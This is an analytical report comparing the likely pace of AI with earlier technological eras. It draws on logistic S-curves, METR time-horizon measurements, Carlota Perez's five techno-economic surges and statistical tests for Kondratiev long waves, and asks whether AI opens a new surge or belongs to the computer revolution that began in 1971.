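# Technological S-curves and the pace of AI: comparison with the canal, railway, telecom and microelectronics eras

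## What an S-curve is and what the question about AI asks

An S-curve, or logistic curve, describes growth that starts slowly, speeds up, then slows as it nears a ceiling. Historians of technology have fitted such curves to the length of canal and railway networks and to the number of cars on the road. Some economists, including the British-Venezuelan scholar Carlota Perez, also hold that industrial economies change in surges of about half a century, each centred on a cluster of new technologies. The question about AI is whether the next surge will take about as long or run much faster.

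How fast AI appears to be moving depends on what is measured. A company can make a new AI model available to hundreds of millions of people on the day of its release, but the firms that employ those people may need years to change how they work. Timing the release therefore gives a much faster pace than timing the reorganisation, and both measurements can be correct.

### Invention, innovation and diffusion

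Since Joseph Schumpeter's work in the 1930s, economists have divided the development of a technology into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention is the first demonstration that something can work, innovation is its first commercial use, and diffusion is its later spread among possible users. Grübler's *Time for a Change*, a mid-1990s essay on how long technologies take to spread, illustrates these stages with nuclear power. In 1942, Enrico Fermi's experimental reactor in Chicago showed that people could control a nuclear chain reaction. Sixteen years later, the Shippingport plant in Pennsylvania began to generate commercial electricity. After about forty more years, over a hundred reactors supplied about 20% of the electricity in the United States.

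Sixteen years from invention to innovation is relatively short. Grübler cites an analysis of several hundred major innovations over two centuries, in which the gap was typically fifteen to forty years. Most inventions never become innovations. In the nineteenth century, American inventors registered more than a thousand patents on devices to catch sparks from wood-burning locomotives. None of them solved the problem, which ended only when diesel and electric engines replaced steam. Curves fitted to famous technologies therefore describe those that succeeded, and leave out the years before anyone could tell which ones would.

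The same division works for AI. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal that reviews legal scholarship, building the next large language model is invention, using it to power a better legal research tool is innovation, and persuading large numbers of law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. The example comes from a review of work by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who class most advances in generative AI so far as invention, with a little innovation. This undercounts innovation on the strict definition, because companies have sold chatbots and coding assistants for several years. Their claim that diffusion still has far to go is harder to dismiss.

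### The logistic equation

The usual formula for an S-curve is

Y(t) = K / (1 + exp(−b(t − tm)))

Y(t) is the growing quantity at time t, such as miles of canal or number of users. K is the saturation level, which the curve approaches. The midpoint, tm, is the date at which Y reaches half of K and grows fastest. A larger value of the constant b makes the curve rise more quickly. The term exp is the exponential function.

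Few people can picture a value of b, so researchers usually quote the 10-to-90 time, Δt, which is the number of years that the process takes to grow from 10% to 90% of K. It follows from the formula in a few steps. When Y is 10% of K, the denominator equals 10, so the exponential term equals 9 and t = tm − ln(9)/b. When Y is 90% of K, the exponential term equals 1/9 and t = tm + ln(9)/b. Subtracting the earlier date from the later one leaves 2 ln(9)/b, or

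Δt = ln(81)/b ≈ 4.39/b

Grübler's fit for United States canals gives a Δt of 31 years, so b is about 0.14 a year. Growth from 1% to 50% of the ceiling takes ln(99)/b, or about 4.6/b, which is slightly longer than Δt. A technology can therefore take decades to reach half its final size and look marginal for much of that time.

Why should growth take this shape at all? The simplest account rests on imitation. The logistic curve is the solution of the equation

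dY/dt = bY(1 − Y/K)

in which Y stands for the existing users, whom others can copy, and the bracket for the share of possible users who have not yet adopted. At first there are plenty of people to persuade but few examples to persuade them. Towards the end examples are everywhere and hardly anyone is left. The process needs no machinery. In November 1830 farm labourers in the Captain Swing movement smashed threshing machines across rural England, and Grübler finds that the count of attacks fits a logistic curve with a ceiling of 250 machines and a 10-to-90 time of 13 days.

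How a technology spreads depends on falling prices, improving performance and resistance from opponents, as well as imitation. It also depends on the scale of the change. Grübler ranks technical changes from small improvements to radically new devices, then whole systems with new forms of management, and finally clusters of systems with new institutions around them. He expects the larger changes to take longer. AI could fit more than one of these levels. A chatbot that drafts an email is a new device, whereas a law firm or hospital rebuilt around AI belongs much nearer the top of the ranking.

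The ceiling can also move. Americans first used cars in place of horses, and that substitution was complete by the 1930s. The number of cars kept growing because cars had opened up long-distance travel and suburban commuting. An estimate of the saturation level for cars based on the number of horses would have been far too low.

### Why the early part looks exponential

While Y is small compared with K, the bracket in the growth equation is close to 1 and the equation reduces to dY/dt = bY, which is exponential growth. Early figures therefore carry very little information about where growth will stop. For example, two technologies might have the same start and the same b, but ceilings of 1,000 and 10,000 users. When a pure exponential would have reached 100 users, the first technology has 91 and the second has 99. Ordinary measurement error could hide that 8% difference.

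This problem arises in measuring AI progress. METR, a research non-profit, estimates the time horizon of AI systems, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that a system can complete at a given success rate, usually 50%. METR interprets the growth in time horizons since 2019 as exponential. In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a logistic curve to 15 leading models released up to November 2025 and found a midpoint of 6 June 2025, which would mean that growth had already begun to slow. Their curve lies closer to the data points than METR's exponential does, but the two fits minimise different errors, so this is only a rough comparison. Ge, Bastani and Bastani also acknowledge that data alone cannot rule out either shape.

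Later models are strong evidence against that curve. A logistic curve levels off at twice its midpoint height, so if the midpoint was in June 2025, the ceiling is below roughly twice the horizon of GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) puts GPT-5's horizon at 214 minutes, which implies a ceiling of about seven hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (METR, May 2026) puts Claude Mythos Preview's horizon at 16 hours or more. METR warns that its tasks cannot reliably measure horizons beyond 16 hours, but even half that figure would exceed the ceiling.

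The same paper makes a second, stronger argument. Ge and colleagues model AI capability as the product of two S-curves, one for base language models and one for the training that teaches models to reason step by step. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially, at a gradually falling rate, until the last curve passes its midpoint, and then flattens. A long record of exponential growth could therefore come from a series of technologies that each level off. Continued growth depends on someone finding the next technology in time, and fitting curves to past data cannot show whether that will happen.

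### Three clocks and a starting date

Much of the disagreement about the speed of AI comes from confusing how fast AI systems improve with how fast people and firms adopt them and how fast economic output changes as a result. Narayanan's *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, matches each stage of a technology's development and spread with its own kind of evidence. Benchmarks measure new methods. Uplift studies, which test how much a tool helps its users, measure products. Surveys track early adoption, and economic indicators track the later adaptation of organisations. A rise in one kind of evidence does not establish a rise in another.

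Equal distances on METR's chart of AI time horizons do not represent equal gains in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They do not dispute the exponential rise, but they find that tasks which take a person between 2 and 30 minutes are nearly all of similar difficulty for AI. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

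On the use clock, depth of use matters a great deal, meaning how much of a user's work a technology does, as opposed to whether the person uses it at all. Narayanan compares a figure of 40% of American adults using generative AI with an estimate that it assists with only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. In their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, he and Kapoor insist that deployment is not diffusion. They note that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months but apparently had only 200 million a year later. They add that nearly a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, fewer than 1% of ChatGPT's users used them on any given day. By their own account, however, use of these models rose dramatically when OpenAI built an automatic switch between models into GPT-5, which suggests that interface design can limit deeper use, as habits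 and institutions do.

Productivity gains can lag a technology's adoption by decades. In *General Purpose Technologies*, Jovanovic and Rousseau (2003) date the arrival of electricity in American industry to 1894. Productivity growth fell as electrification began and started to recover only after 1915, when small electric motors and central power grids spread.

Electricity is a standard example of a general-purpose technology, which economists define as one that spreads to most sectors, keeps improving and so gets cheaper for its users, and makes it easier to invent further products and processes. Jovanovic and Rousseau, who take these three traits from the economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg, caution that most technologies have each trait to some extent, so the distinction is a matter of degree. By their measures, electricity spread more widely across industries than information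 technology did, while information technology improved faster and prompted more invention. AI might likewise score high on one trait and low on another, and we can't infer its pace from the label alone.

Any measure of speed also depends on the start date. Jovanovic and Rousseau chose 1894 for electricity because it then supplied about 1% of the horsepower in the median manufacturing industry. To treat both technologies alike, they started the era of information technology in 1971, when it reached 1% of the capital stock in the median industry. Intel's first microprocessor came out the same year. The rule is consistent, although a share of horsepower and a share of capital are different measures. Counted from those dates, American households took up the personal computer about as fast as they had taken up electricity. But affordable personal computers appeared only in the 1980s, and counted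 from then, the computer appears to have spread much faster. The possible start dates for AI are even further apart. In 2026, AI is seventy years old if counted from the 1956 workshop at Dartmouth College that gave the field its name, and not quite four if counted from the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

### From Kondratiev to Perez

The idea that whole economies move in long swings is older than the practice of fitting curves to technologies. In the 1920s the Soviet economist Nikolai Kondratiev described long waves of roughly fifty years in prices and interest rates, one from 1790 to 1849 and another from 1850 to 1896. Two Dutch economists, Jacob van Gelderen and Salomon de Wolff, had made similar proposals shortly before. Schumpeter named the waves after Kondratiev in 1939 and attributed them to major innovations arriving in clusters, each of which sets off a burst of investment. From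 the 1980s the British economist Christopher Freeman and Perez studied how technologies and institutions fit together. In *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002), Perez describes surges rather than waves, counts five since 1771, and ties each to a techno-economic paradigm, the shared way of organising firms and work that develops around its technologies. Grübler links long waves to S-curves by arguing that when many related technologies approach their ceilings together, the average pace of change drops and a new cluster has an opportunity to grow. Many academic economists have never accepted that long waves exist.

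### The claims to test

The first claim is that surges typically last about half a century, and that change led by AI will take about as long. The claim concerns use and output, so rapid gains on benchmarks do not refute it. A surge could be shorter even if each technology in it spread no faster than before. Grübler finds no sign that individual technologies spread more quickly than they once did, other things being equal, but he points out that many more of them are now in use at once, which can raise the overall pace of change.

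Another claim is that each era has depended on a denser energy source than the one before, as coal succeeded wood and oil succeeded coal, and that an AI era will need a denser source still. "Denser" can refer to the energy in a kilogram or litre of fuel (energy density) or to the power from a square metre of ground (power density), and a claim that is true for one may be false for the other.

The last claim is that AI breaks the historical pattern because it can speed up its own development. Railways carried the iron for more railways, but they did not design better locomotives. If better AI accelerates the research that produces better AI, a feedback called the AI research loop in this report, capability could advance faster than in any earlier surge. Use and output would not necessarily keep up. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in AI as Normal Technology that the main obstacles to building and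 deploying powerful AI are regulation, organisations and human habits, which better technical design cannot remove. They concede in a footnote that their thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI learns to improve itself.

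## Perez's account of five technological revolutions and where it places AI

Carlota Perez places AI inside the computer revolution, which she dates from 1971, and does not think it has begun a new technological revolution. In her account, a revolution is a cluster of connected technologies that changes how the whole economy works, and no single technology can be one, however powerful. Some writers who use her scheme disagree with her about AI. Their dispute affects any comparison of speed, because it concerns the date from which AI's progress should be measured.

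### The five surges

In *Technological revolutions and techno-economic paradigms*, Perez (2009) defines a technological revolution as a group of technology systems that depend strongly on one another and can also transform industries outside the group. A technology system is a set of connected industries that grows around a radical innovation. Television, for example, creates work for makers of receivers and broadcasting equipment, for advertisers and for repair shops. A revolution transforms other industries through its techno-economic paradigm. This forms as managers and engineers learn which inputs, machines and forms of organisation are now most profitable, and their practice becomes the common sense of the period.

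Every revolution has a key input, which must be cheap and getting cheaper, plentiful for the foreseeable future, useful almost everywhere, and able to make capital and labour more productive. Each revolution also brings new infrastructure that widens markets. Perez gives the example of Wedgwood's pottery, which could not go far by mule without breaking but could reach the world by river, canal and sea.

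The table's opening events, inputs and infrastructure come mainly from that paper. The crisis dates come from Perez and Murray Leach (2022), in *Technological Revolutions*, a survey of rival theories for a European research project.

| Surge | Opening event | Key input | Main infrastructure | Crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial Revolution, from 1771 | Arkwright's mill opens in Cromford, England | Water power | Canals, turnpike roads | 1797–1801 |
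| Steam and railways, from 1829 | Trial of the Rocket locomotive for the Liverpool–Manchester railway | Coal | National railways, telegraph, postal service | 1848–50 |
| Steel, electricity and heavy engineering, from 1875 | Carnegie's Bessemer steel plant opens in Pittsburgh | Steel | Steamship routes, transcontinental railways, worldwide telegraph | 1890–95 |
| Oil, cars and mass production, from 1908 | First Model T leaves Ford's Detroit plant | Oil | Roads, airports, electricity in homes and industry | 1929–33 in Europe, 1929–43 in the United States |
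| Information and telecommunications, from 1971 | Intel announces its microprocessor in California | Microprocessors | Digital telecommunications, the internet | 2000–03, then 2008 with no end date |

The canal, railway, telecom and microelectronics eras often used in comparisons with AI do not match Perez's list. The sequence leaves out her steel and oil surges and splits her fifth surge in two, since she treats microelectronics and digital telecommunications as parts of one revolution. Telecommunications as a whole would not be a separate era in her account because it developed across several surges. The telegraph first spread along railway lines, the worldwide telegraph and the first national telephone systems belong to the steel surge, and worldwide telephone links belong to the age of oil and the car.

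Leaving out steel and oil also hides how much the surges varied in length. The intervals between Perez's opening dates are 58, 46, 33 and 63 years. They average exactly 50, which supports the phrase "half a century", but the steel surge, at 33 years, was the shortest of the four complete cases, and the oil surge, at 63, was the longest.

### How a surge unfolds

Perez divides each surge into an installation period and a deployment period, with a crisis between them, and splits each period into two. She also distinguishes financial capital from production capital. Owners of financial capital can move it quickly between industries in search of the best return. Production capital belongs to firms that make and sell particular things, so they are tied to their factories, staff and customers for years.

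The opening phase, irruption, begins when profitable projects from the previous revolution are running out. Investors with idle money start to back people experimenting with the new technologies. The new industries are small at this stage, and most of the economy still works the old way.

In the next phase, frenzy, early successes attract far more money than sound projects can absorb. Speculators push up the price of shares or property, and a few people become very rich while older trades and regions decline. Investors pay for more infrastructure than current demand requires. Some lose their savings in the crash, but the canals, tracks or cables remain, and others can often use them cheaply later.

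The crash and the recession after it make up the turning point. Perez and Murray Leach argue that recession exposes the inequality that grew during the boom, feeds populism and pressures governments to restrain finance and protect workers. Governments may not do so, and a golden age follows only if an arrangement that benefits both business and society has enough political support.

If that happens, the economy enters synergy, in which production capital takes the lead. Firms adopt methods that others have proved, and more of the population shares in the gains. Maturity comes when markets fill up and improvements become minor. Perez's example is home electrical appliances, which began with the refrigerator and the washing machine and ended with the electric carving knife. Profits then fall, investors look elsewhere, and another irruption can begin.

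Perez argues that public institutions such as ministries and school systems adapt later than firms because they have no rivals to threaten their survival or show them how to change. A firm that keeps outdated methods loses business to competitors that have changed. She estimates that public institutions typically lag by 20 to 30 years and adopt the new principles only under political pressure. In the 1960s a government ministry, with its manuals and hierarchy, looked much like a mass-production company. By 2009 large companies had become flexible networks, and ministries had only begun to follow.

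Installation and deployment each last 20 to 30 years, according to Wladawsky-Berger (2024), a writer on innovation who has discussed the theory with Perez since 2005. They may take this long because builders need decades to complete national infrastructure, managers have to unlearn habits that once worked, institutions suited to the old paradigm obstruct the new one, and a new generation has to take over. At a 2017 roundtable, Perez attributed the unusual length of the computer surge partly to longer lives, which have delayed the handover of power to younger people who grew up with digital technology.

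These are plausible reasons for slow change, but Perez does not derive the figure of 50 to 60 years from them. Her theory has no equivalent of the constant b in a logistic curve, so a reader cannot calculate how much a surge would shorten if one of the causes weakened. For example, AI tools might reduce the time managers need to learn new methods without speeding up the replacement of one generation by another, and the theory gives no weights for combining these effects.

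### The railway surge as an example

The railway surge is the easiest to follow, because railways were its infrastructure, its best-known product and the object of its speculation. In 1829 the Rocket locomotive succeeded in trials for the Liverpool–Manchester line. Coal was already cheap in Britain, and steam engines let factory owners build away from rivers. Perez compares Manchester's role in this surge with Silicon Valley's in the age of microelectronics.

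During the 1840s, investors rushed into railway shares in the boom known as the railway mania. The same years brought severe hardship in the industrial towns and the rise of Chartism, a mass movement for the vote. Perez and Murray Leach date the turning point to 1848–50.

In the Victorian boom that followed, railways, the telegraph and the penny post let banks that had served a single town grow into national branch networks. The railway companies had grown so large that they needed new management methods, which other firms could copy. Engels complained to Marx in 1857 that long prosperity had made the masses lethargic. Trade unions were replacing the revolts of the previous decade, and skilled and educated workers in the growing cities began to live more comfortably.

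By the 1870s steel was replacing iron. Carnegie's Pittsburgh plant opened in 1875, and steel rails and steamships soon connected markets across continents and oceans. On Perez's dates, the railway surge therefore lasted 46 years: 19 before the crisis, two during it and 25 afterwards.

The order of events fits the scheme well, but the evidence that government action produced the golden age is weaker for the Victorian boom than for later surges. For those, Perez and Murray Leach can point to social insurance in Britain and Germany and antitrust campaigns in the United States around 1900, and to welfare states and mass home ownership after 1945. For the Victorian boom, they mostly describe prosperity calming the workers, so in their account growth came before the social settlement. If deployment can begin without major reform, slow institutions need not delay AI for as long as the theory suggests.

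### Why Perez places AI in the computer surge

In her 2024 article *What Is AI's Place in History?*, which Wladawsky-Berger quotes at length, Perez accepts that AI will transform or eliminate many industries and create new ones. But she argues that "a revolutionary technology is not the same thing as a technological revolution". AI runs on the internet, which runs on powerful microprocessors, and all of them mechanise mental rather than manual work. She describes microprocessors and software as the first stage of the computer revolution. The next was the internet, which the United States government handed to private companies in the 1990s, and AI may prove to be a third leap.

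Perez compares AI to electricity, as Wladawsky-Berger (2025) explains in a later account of the same article. Electric light, trams and factory motors changed cities and work so much that people could reasonably have called electrification a revolution. But electrical equipment and long-distance cables needed inexpensive steel, so Perez treats electricity as one branch of the steel and heavy-engineering surge. In a 2025 article listed on Perez's website, the business scholar Rita McGrath draws on Perez's analysis to compare AI to plastic, which she says did not start the petrochemical era but made it ubiquitous in people's lives.

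Perez's theory also implies that products arriving late in a surge should spread faster, because users already have the habits and equipment the products need. Air conditioning took 24 years from 1954 to reach 90% of new American cars, while radial tyres, introduced in 1970, took less than eight. ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users less than three years after its launch, according to *Brace for a crash before the golden age of AI* (2025), an Irish Times column based partly on an interview with Perez. Those users already had phones, browsers and broadband. Such rapid uptake supports her case because it is what one would expect of a new product in an established system. It does not show that AI has started a faster surge.

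The argument that AI belongs to the fifth surge because it needs microprocessors is weaker, since every surge has relied on technologies from the one before. Ford's cars were made largely of steel, and his factories ran on electricity, yet Perez counts mass production as a new revolution rather than part of the steel age. By her criteria, a new surge would need a new key input, new infrastructure and a new common sense about how to organise work. AI still uses the microprocessors and networks of the fifth surge. It is much less certain whether AI will produce a new way of organising firms, and it may be too early to tell.

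Perez also allows that AI could be a forerunner, a technology that appears before the revolution in which it becomes central. Computers were forerunners in the 1950s and 1960s, when they were expensive machines for large organisations, and the microprocessor later put them at the centre of the economy. She suggests that a sixth revolution may combine AI with biotechnology and new materials. On this reading, the sixth revolution has no starting date yet.

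Perez's more recent remarks are more about finance than about how to classify AI. In the August 2025 column, she said she had never seen a golden age without a crash. She also warned that the bursting of an AI bubble could set off wider instability, because capital markets had turned to speculation such as crypto and global debt exceeded three times world output. In another remark that month, also listed on her website, she said the present was no different from earlier cycles, all of which had included crashes. The 2026 entries on that list are mostly by other writers, several of whom apply her scheme to AI investment. None contains a new argument by Perez about whether AI starts a surge.

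### The case for a sixth surge

The simplest argument against Perez is that the computer surge is old, but age alone is weak evidence. The surge turned 55 in 2026, five years more than the average interval between her opening dates. The oil surge lasted 63 years, though, and a computer surge of that length would run until 2034. Battelle Media's *Is AI the “Big Bang” or Merely a “Turning Point”?* (2025) sets out the reasoning that if the internet revolution has reached saturation, AI must be the next one. Burnett's *Understanding Technological Revolutions* also treats a sixth surge as arguably under way.

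Battelle Media also doubts the conclusion, and suggests that generative AI may mark the turning point between decades of disruption by the internet and a period in which people benefit from it. This changes the meaning of Perez's term, because for her a turning point is a recession and a political contest, which no product can provide.

Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, argues instead in *The Death and Birth of Technological Revolutions* (2021) that computing had already entered deployment. This reading reasonably fits the two decades after the dot-com crash, when large, profitable firms spread smartphones and cloud computing to most of the world. If the crash of 2000–03 was the turning point, installation took 29 years, and deployment had lasted more than two decades by 2026. The computer surge would then be close to its normal end, and a new revolution would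 be due around the time chatbots appeared.

Perez has consistently rejected this dating. Wladawsky-Berger has asked her several times when deployment would begin, and she has replied that neither the dot-com crash nor the crash that followed the housing boom brought the necessary financial correction. In her view, investors still pursued short-term gains over long-term production. She and Thompson disagree about what counts as deployment. Thompson gives more weight to the wide use of mature products, while Perez also requires finance to serve production and the gains to reach most of society.

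Patents offer more systematic evidence. In *Is artificial intelligence leading to a new technological paradigm?* (2025), Damioli and colleagues combined worldwide data on AI patents from 2000 to 2016 with information about the applicants. They found several features that economists in Schumpeter's tradition associate with the emergence of a new technological paradigm. AI patenting accelerated and spread from the computing industries to services. It also became less concentrated as new, young and smaller applicants displaced established leaders. AI patents also appeared to stimulate further inventions.

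These findings make it hard to treat AI as a minor improvement to computing, but they do not show whether it is a separate revolution. Electricity would probably have passed the same tests in the 1880s, and Perez still counts it as part of the steel surge. Patents also measure invention rather than use, and developers keep many software advances secret or publish them without a patent. Most importantly, the data end in 2016, six years before ChatGPT.

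Conditions may have changed since then. daily.dev's *AI could be the end of the digital wave* summarises an essay that gives three reasons for seeing AI as late deployment of the computer surge: start-up funding collapsed in 2022, breakthroughs have come from capital-rich incumbents, and digital platforms have already saturated most of the sectors they can serve. The essay compares AI with lean production, which refined mass production without replacing it. Its claim about incumbents conflicts with the turnover that Damioli and colleagues found, and it leaves out OpenAI, founded in 2015, and Anthropic, founded in 2021. But those two companies needed enormous amounts of money, much of it from established technology firms, so the record does not fully support either the essay's view or the pattern of turnover.

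Some scholars divide this history differently. In *The Second Machine Age* (2014), Erik Brynjolfsson and Andrew McAfee, both then at MIT, recognise only two machine ages. The first replaced muscle power, and the second began when computers started to take over skilled mental work, which Perez and Murray Leach take them to mean the 2010s. Markku Wilenius, a futures researcher, places the present in a sixth wave of intelligent and resource-efficient technologies. Perez and Murray Leach place the same years at the threshold of the fifth surge's deployment, so they and Wilenius number the same technologies differently.

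### What the starting date does to the comparison

If AI is the latest stage of the surge that began in 1971, its rapid spread reflects the value of infrastructure that others had already built. The computer surge as a whole has been slow. It has already lasted longer than two of the four earlier surges and, on Perez's account, has still not reached its golden age.

If AI is instead counted as a separate surge, it looks young. One possible starting date is 2012, when a neural network called AlexNet won an image-recognition contest by a wide margin and many researchers turned to such networks. Another is 2022, when ChatGPT launched. The table shows how old the surge would be in 2026 under each starting date, and the year in which each earlier surge reached that age.

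| Clock starts | Age in 2026 | Same age in the railway surge | Same age in the oil and car surge | Same age in the computer surge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1971, microprocessor | 55 years | Already over (1884) | 1963 | 2026 |
| 2012, AlexNet | 14 years | 1843 | 1922 | 1985 |
| 2022, ChatGPT | 4 years | 1833 | 1912 | 1975 |

The implied forecasts are just as far apart. In the four earlier surges, the crisis began between 15 and 26 years after the opening event. Counting from 2012 puts the crisis between 2027 and 2038, and counting from 2022 puts it between 2037 and 2048. Counting from 1971 would have put it between 1986 and 1997, too early for either of the crashes in Perez's chronology and decades before the crash that she expected in 2025.

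Perez dates each surge from the event that showed entrepreneurs a large new field of profitable opportunities, and leaves out earlier development. Cars were on sale well before the Model T, and computers were in use long before 1971. If AI does count as its own surge, this rule favours ChatGPT as the starting point over AlexNet, which impressed researchers more than investors or the public. Leaving out the slow beginnings makes every surge look faster, so a fair comparison must leave them out for AI as well.

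Other traditions date the revolutions later. The economist Andrew Tylecote follows the older practice of opening a period with an economic upswing, and dates his revolutions from 1780, 1850, 1896 and 1945. Perez and Murray Leach point out that all but the first of these dates match the starts of her golden ages almost exactly. By his method, the age of the car began in 1945, nearly four decades after the first Model T. An AI era would begin only when AI was lifting growth across the economy, and its early years of heavy investment would belong to the previous period.

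### How far the scheme can be tested

Perez bases her pattern on only five surges, and only four of them have finished. She chose their dates knowing what happened next, and she had considerable freedom because each surge offers several possible opening events, core countries and crashes. For example, the oil surge has one turning point for Europe and a much longer one for the United States. The golden age of the steel surge overlaps the opening of the oil surge by more than a decade, and the computer surge has two crises. Each choice has a historical justification, but together they make it easier to find a regular pattern.

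The survey by Perez and Murray Leach describes many other ways scholars have divided the same history. Brynjolfsson and McAfee divide it into two periods, the American economist Robert Gordon into three industrial revolutions, and Klaus Schwab, founder of the World Economic Forum, into four. Gordon puts electricity and the car in the same revolution, whereas Perez puts them in different ones. Given that disagreement, it is unsurprising that scholars also disagree about whether AI belongs with the microprocessor.

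A stronger test would compare the scheme with events after Perez's book appeared in 2002. In March of that year, the economist W. Brian Arthur used her work to argue that the golden age of the information revolution had yet to come. The *Introduction* (2012) to a volume of essays in Perez's honour treats the financial crisis of 2008 as a striking confirmation of the scheme, another turning point after roughly half a century. A major crash did happen, so the turbulence was not over in 2002.

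The golden age that should have followed has been harder to identify. In a 2011 talk, summarized in the *Interviews and Podcasts* list on her website, Carlota Perez placed the world in the middle period before a production boom. In a 2019 interview she compared current conditions with the 1930s, and in 2020 she was still discussing the turning point. Perez and Murray Leach placed the turning point in the spring of 2022. In August 2025 the Irish Times column put AI back in the installation phase, with a crash still ahead. Earlier turning points lasted between two and fourteen years, and this one, if it began in 2008, had lasted eighteen by 2026.

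Perez can explain the delay, since she has always said that a golden age depends on political action. But this condition also makes her theory harder to refute, because prosperity that spreads after a crash counts as support for it, while prosperity that fails to spread can be blamed on government inaction.

Her defenders reply that critics want the wrong kind of proof. Perez and Murray Leach say that historical data on growth and productivity are scarce and contentious, and that totals such as GDP hide more than they reveal. They argue that schemes like hers are theoretical frameworks, each built to answer particular questions, and cannot be judged simply correct or incorrect. In *From long waves to great surges*, Perez (2015) deliberately abandons the Kondratiev wave, so evidence against regular cycles in output does not directly refute her. In a review of her book *Technological Revolutions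 and Financial Capital*, Roehner (2003) defends following one mechanism through many episodes, because a historian of a single period might miss it.

This is a fair defence of the scheme as a guide to history. The scheme directs attention to finance, infrastructure and institutions, which a chart of AI capabilities leaves out. Income data also give some support to its account of inequality. The top 1% of American taxpayers received close to a quarter of all income during the installation periods of both the oil and the computer surges, and a much smaller share in between. But the series covers only one complete surge, as Perez and Murray Leach acknowledge.

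The defence is less helpful when the scheme is used as a forecast. If no one can judge a framework correct or incorrect, it cannot support the claim that an AI-led transformation will take 50 years. To make such a claim testable, its supporters would have to set the starting date and define deployment in advance. Evidence against them would then include a broad rise in living standards from AI without a financial crash. It would also include a surge with its own key input that reorganises most firms and public institutions within 15 or 20 years, which is less time than Perez allows for the institutional lag alone.

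## Statistical tests for long waves

Economists have tested for long waves in prices, world output and lists of major innovations. They have found long swings in all three, but only weak evidence that the swings recur at regular intervals. Statistical tests are useful because a historian who already knows when the booms and slumps came can usually find a way to divide the past into fifty-year periods. A real cycle should also appear in records that nobody has divided beforehand, which makes a test harder to bias.

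### Prices and the effects of smoothing

Kondratiev studied prices, interest rates, foreign trade and the output of coal and pig iron, mainly in England, France and the United States. He fitted a long-term trend to each series, subtracted it and smoothed the remainder with a moving average, which replaces each year's value with the mean of the years around it. Korotayev and Tsirel (2010), in *A Spectral Analysis of World GDP Dynamics*, review the objections to this method. Kondratiev's trend curves were often elaborate, and he never made clear what they represented. Silverberg (2003), in *Long Waves*, explains that without a good reason to prefer one trend, an economist can produce almost any long cycle by choosing which curve to subtract. Applying moving averages repeatedly can also generate cycles of any length, a problem statisticians call the Slutsky effect.

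A later study of wholesale prices allows a rough calculation of how much smoothing can do. Nakicenovic (1988), in *Dynamics of Change and Long Waves*, measured how far British and American prices departed from their 51-year moving average, then smoothed those departures with a 25-year moving average. An N-year moving average multiplies the height of a cycle lasting P years by

sin(πN/P) / (N sin(π/P))

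By the formula, a 50-year cycle keeps about 65% of its height after both steps. A 35-year cycle keeps 42%, a 100-year cycle 34% and a 10-year cycle 13%, while a 25-year cycle disappears. Because the two steps preserve 50-year cycles best, they could produce half-century swings in a price series with no regular rhythm. Nakicenovic acknowledges that such smoothing can introduce spurious fluctuations, and offers his dates only as a rough guide.

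Part of the price wave is visible without smoothing, since the raw American figures peak clearly around 1815, 1865 and 1920. But each peak came during or just after a major war, which suggests a simpler explanation than technology. After 1945 prices rose almost continuously and the wave disappeared. The longer British record is also less regular than its average interval suggests. On Nakicenovic's dates, the troughs from 1623 to 1945 are 58, 58, 34, 67, 55 and 50 years apart.

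### World output

A long wave in output would be better evidence of recurring technological revolutions than a long wave in prices, because such revolutions are supposed to change how much an economy can produce. The standard tool for detecting these waves is spectral analysis, which splits a series into regular cycles of different lengths and measures how much of the variation each one accounts for.

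Korotayev and Tsirel applied spectral analysis to the annual growth of world GDP from 1871 to 2007 and found a cycle of 52 to 53 years. The cycle's strength depended heavily on how they treated the world wars and the years between them.

| Version of the series | Share of variation in the long cycle | Significance |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | About 5% | Not significant |
| 1914–19 and 1939–46 replaced by the average for each period | No more than 8% | Not significant |
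| All of 1914–46 replaced by a constant | About 20%, including a 17-year cycle | 6–7% alone, 4–5% with the 17-year cycle |

The significance figures are estimates of how often a peak of that size would appear by chance if there were no cycle, and researchers conventionally look for less than 5%. The long cycle meets that threshold only in the last version, and only when combined with the 17-year cycle. Korotayev and Tsirel justify combining the two by noting that three times 17.2 or 17.3 years is almost exactly 52, so the shorter cycle may be a component of the longer one.

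Removing the war years is reasonable, since a war can depress output for reasons unrelated to technology. But the last version removes 33 of the 137 years, including the Great Depression, which long-wave theorists regard as one of their clearest downswings. A test that finds long waves only when that episode is left out gives the theory little support. Trying several versions of the data also makes it more likely that one of them will give a p-value just below 5% by chance.

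A simpler comparison in the same paper shows that world output grew faster in each supposed upswing than in the downswings on either side, under both of the dating schemes that Korotayev and Tsirel tried. In 1947–73, for example, output grew by 4.84% a year, against 1.50% in 1914–46 and 3.05% in 1974–91. This confirms that growth was uneven, but economists chose the boundaries between phases knowing when the booms and slumps had occurred, so faster growth in the upswings is partly built into the comparison.

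Other researchers have had less success finding long waves. In 1992 Rainer Metz reported them in the output of eight European countries, but he later withdrew the finding. Several studies of national output found none. Silverberg points to a general difficulty that the economist Clive Granger described in 1966. The spectra of economic series usually decline smoothly from long cycles to short ones, with no pronounced peak, which means that such series contain swings of every length. Fifty-year waves may stand out only because they are near the longest cycle the available records can reveal, and longer records might show longer waves.

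Even a single fitted wave can yield conflicting forecasts. Korotayev and Tsirel could not decide whether the crisis of 2008–09 had opened a long downswing or was a dip before an upswing that would peak in 2018–20.

### Counts of major innovations

If technology drives the waves, major innovations might arrive in bunches. The German economist Gerhard Mensch argued in 1975 that they do, and that depressions cause the bunching. In his view, firms neglect radical ideas while they earn enough from existing products, until falling profits make them desperate enough to try something new.

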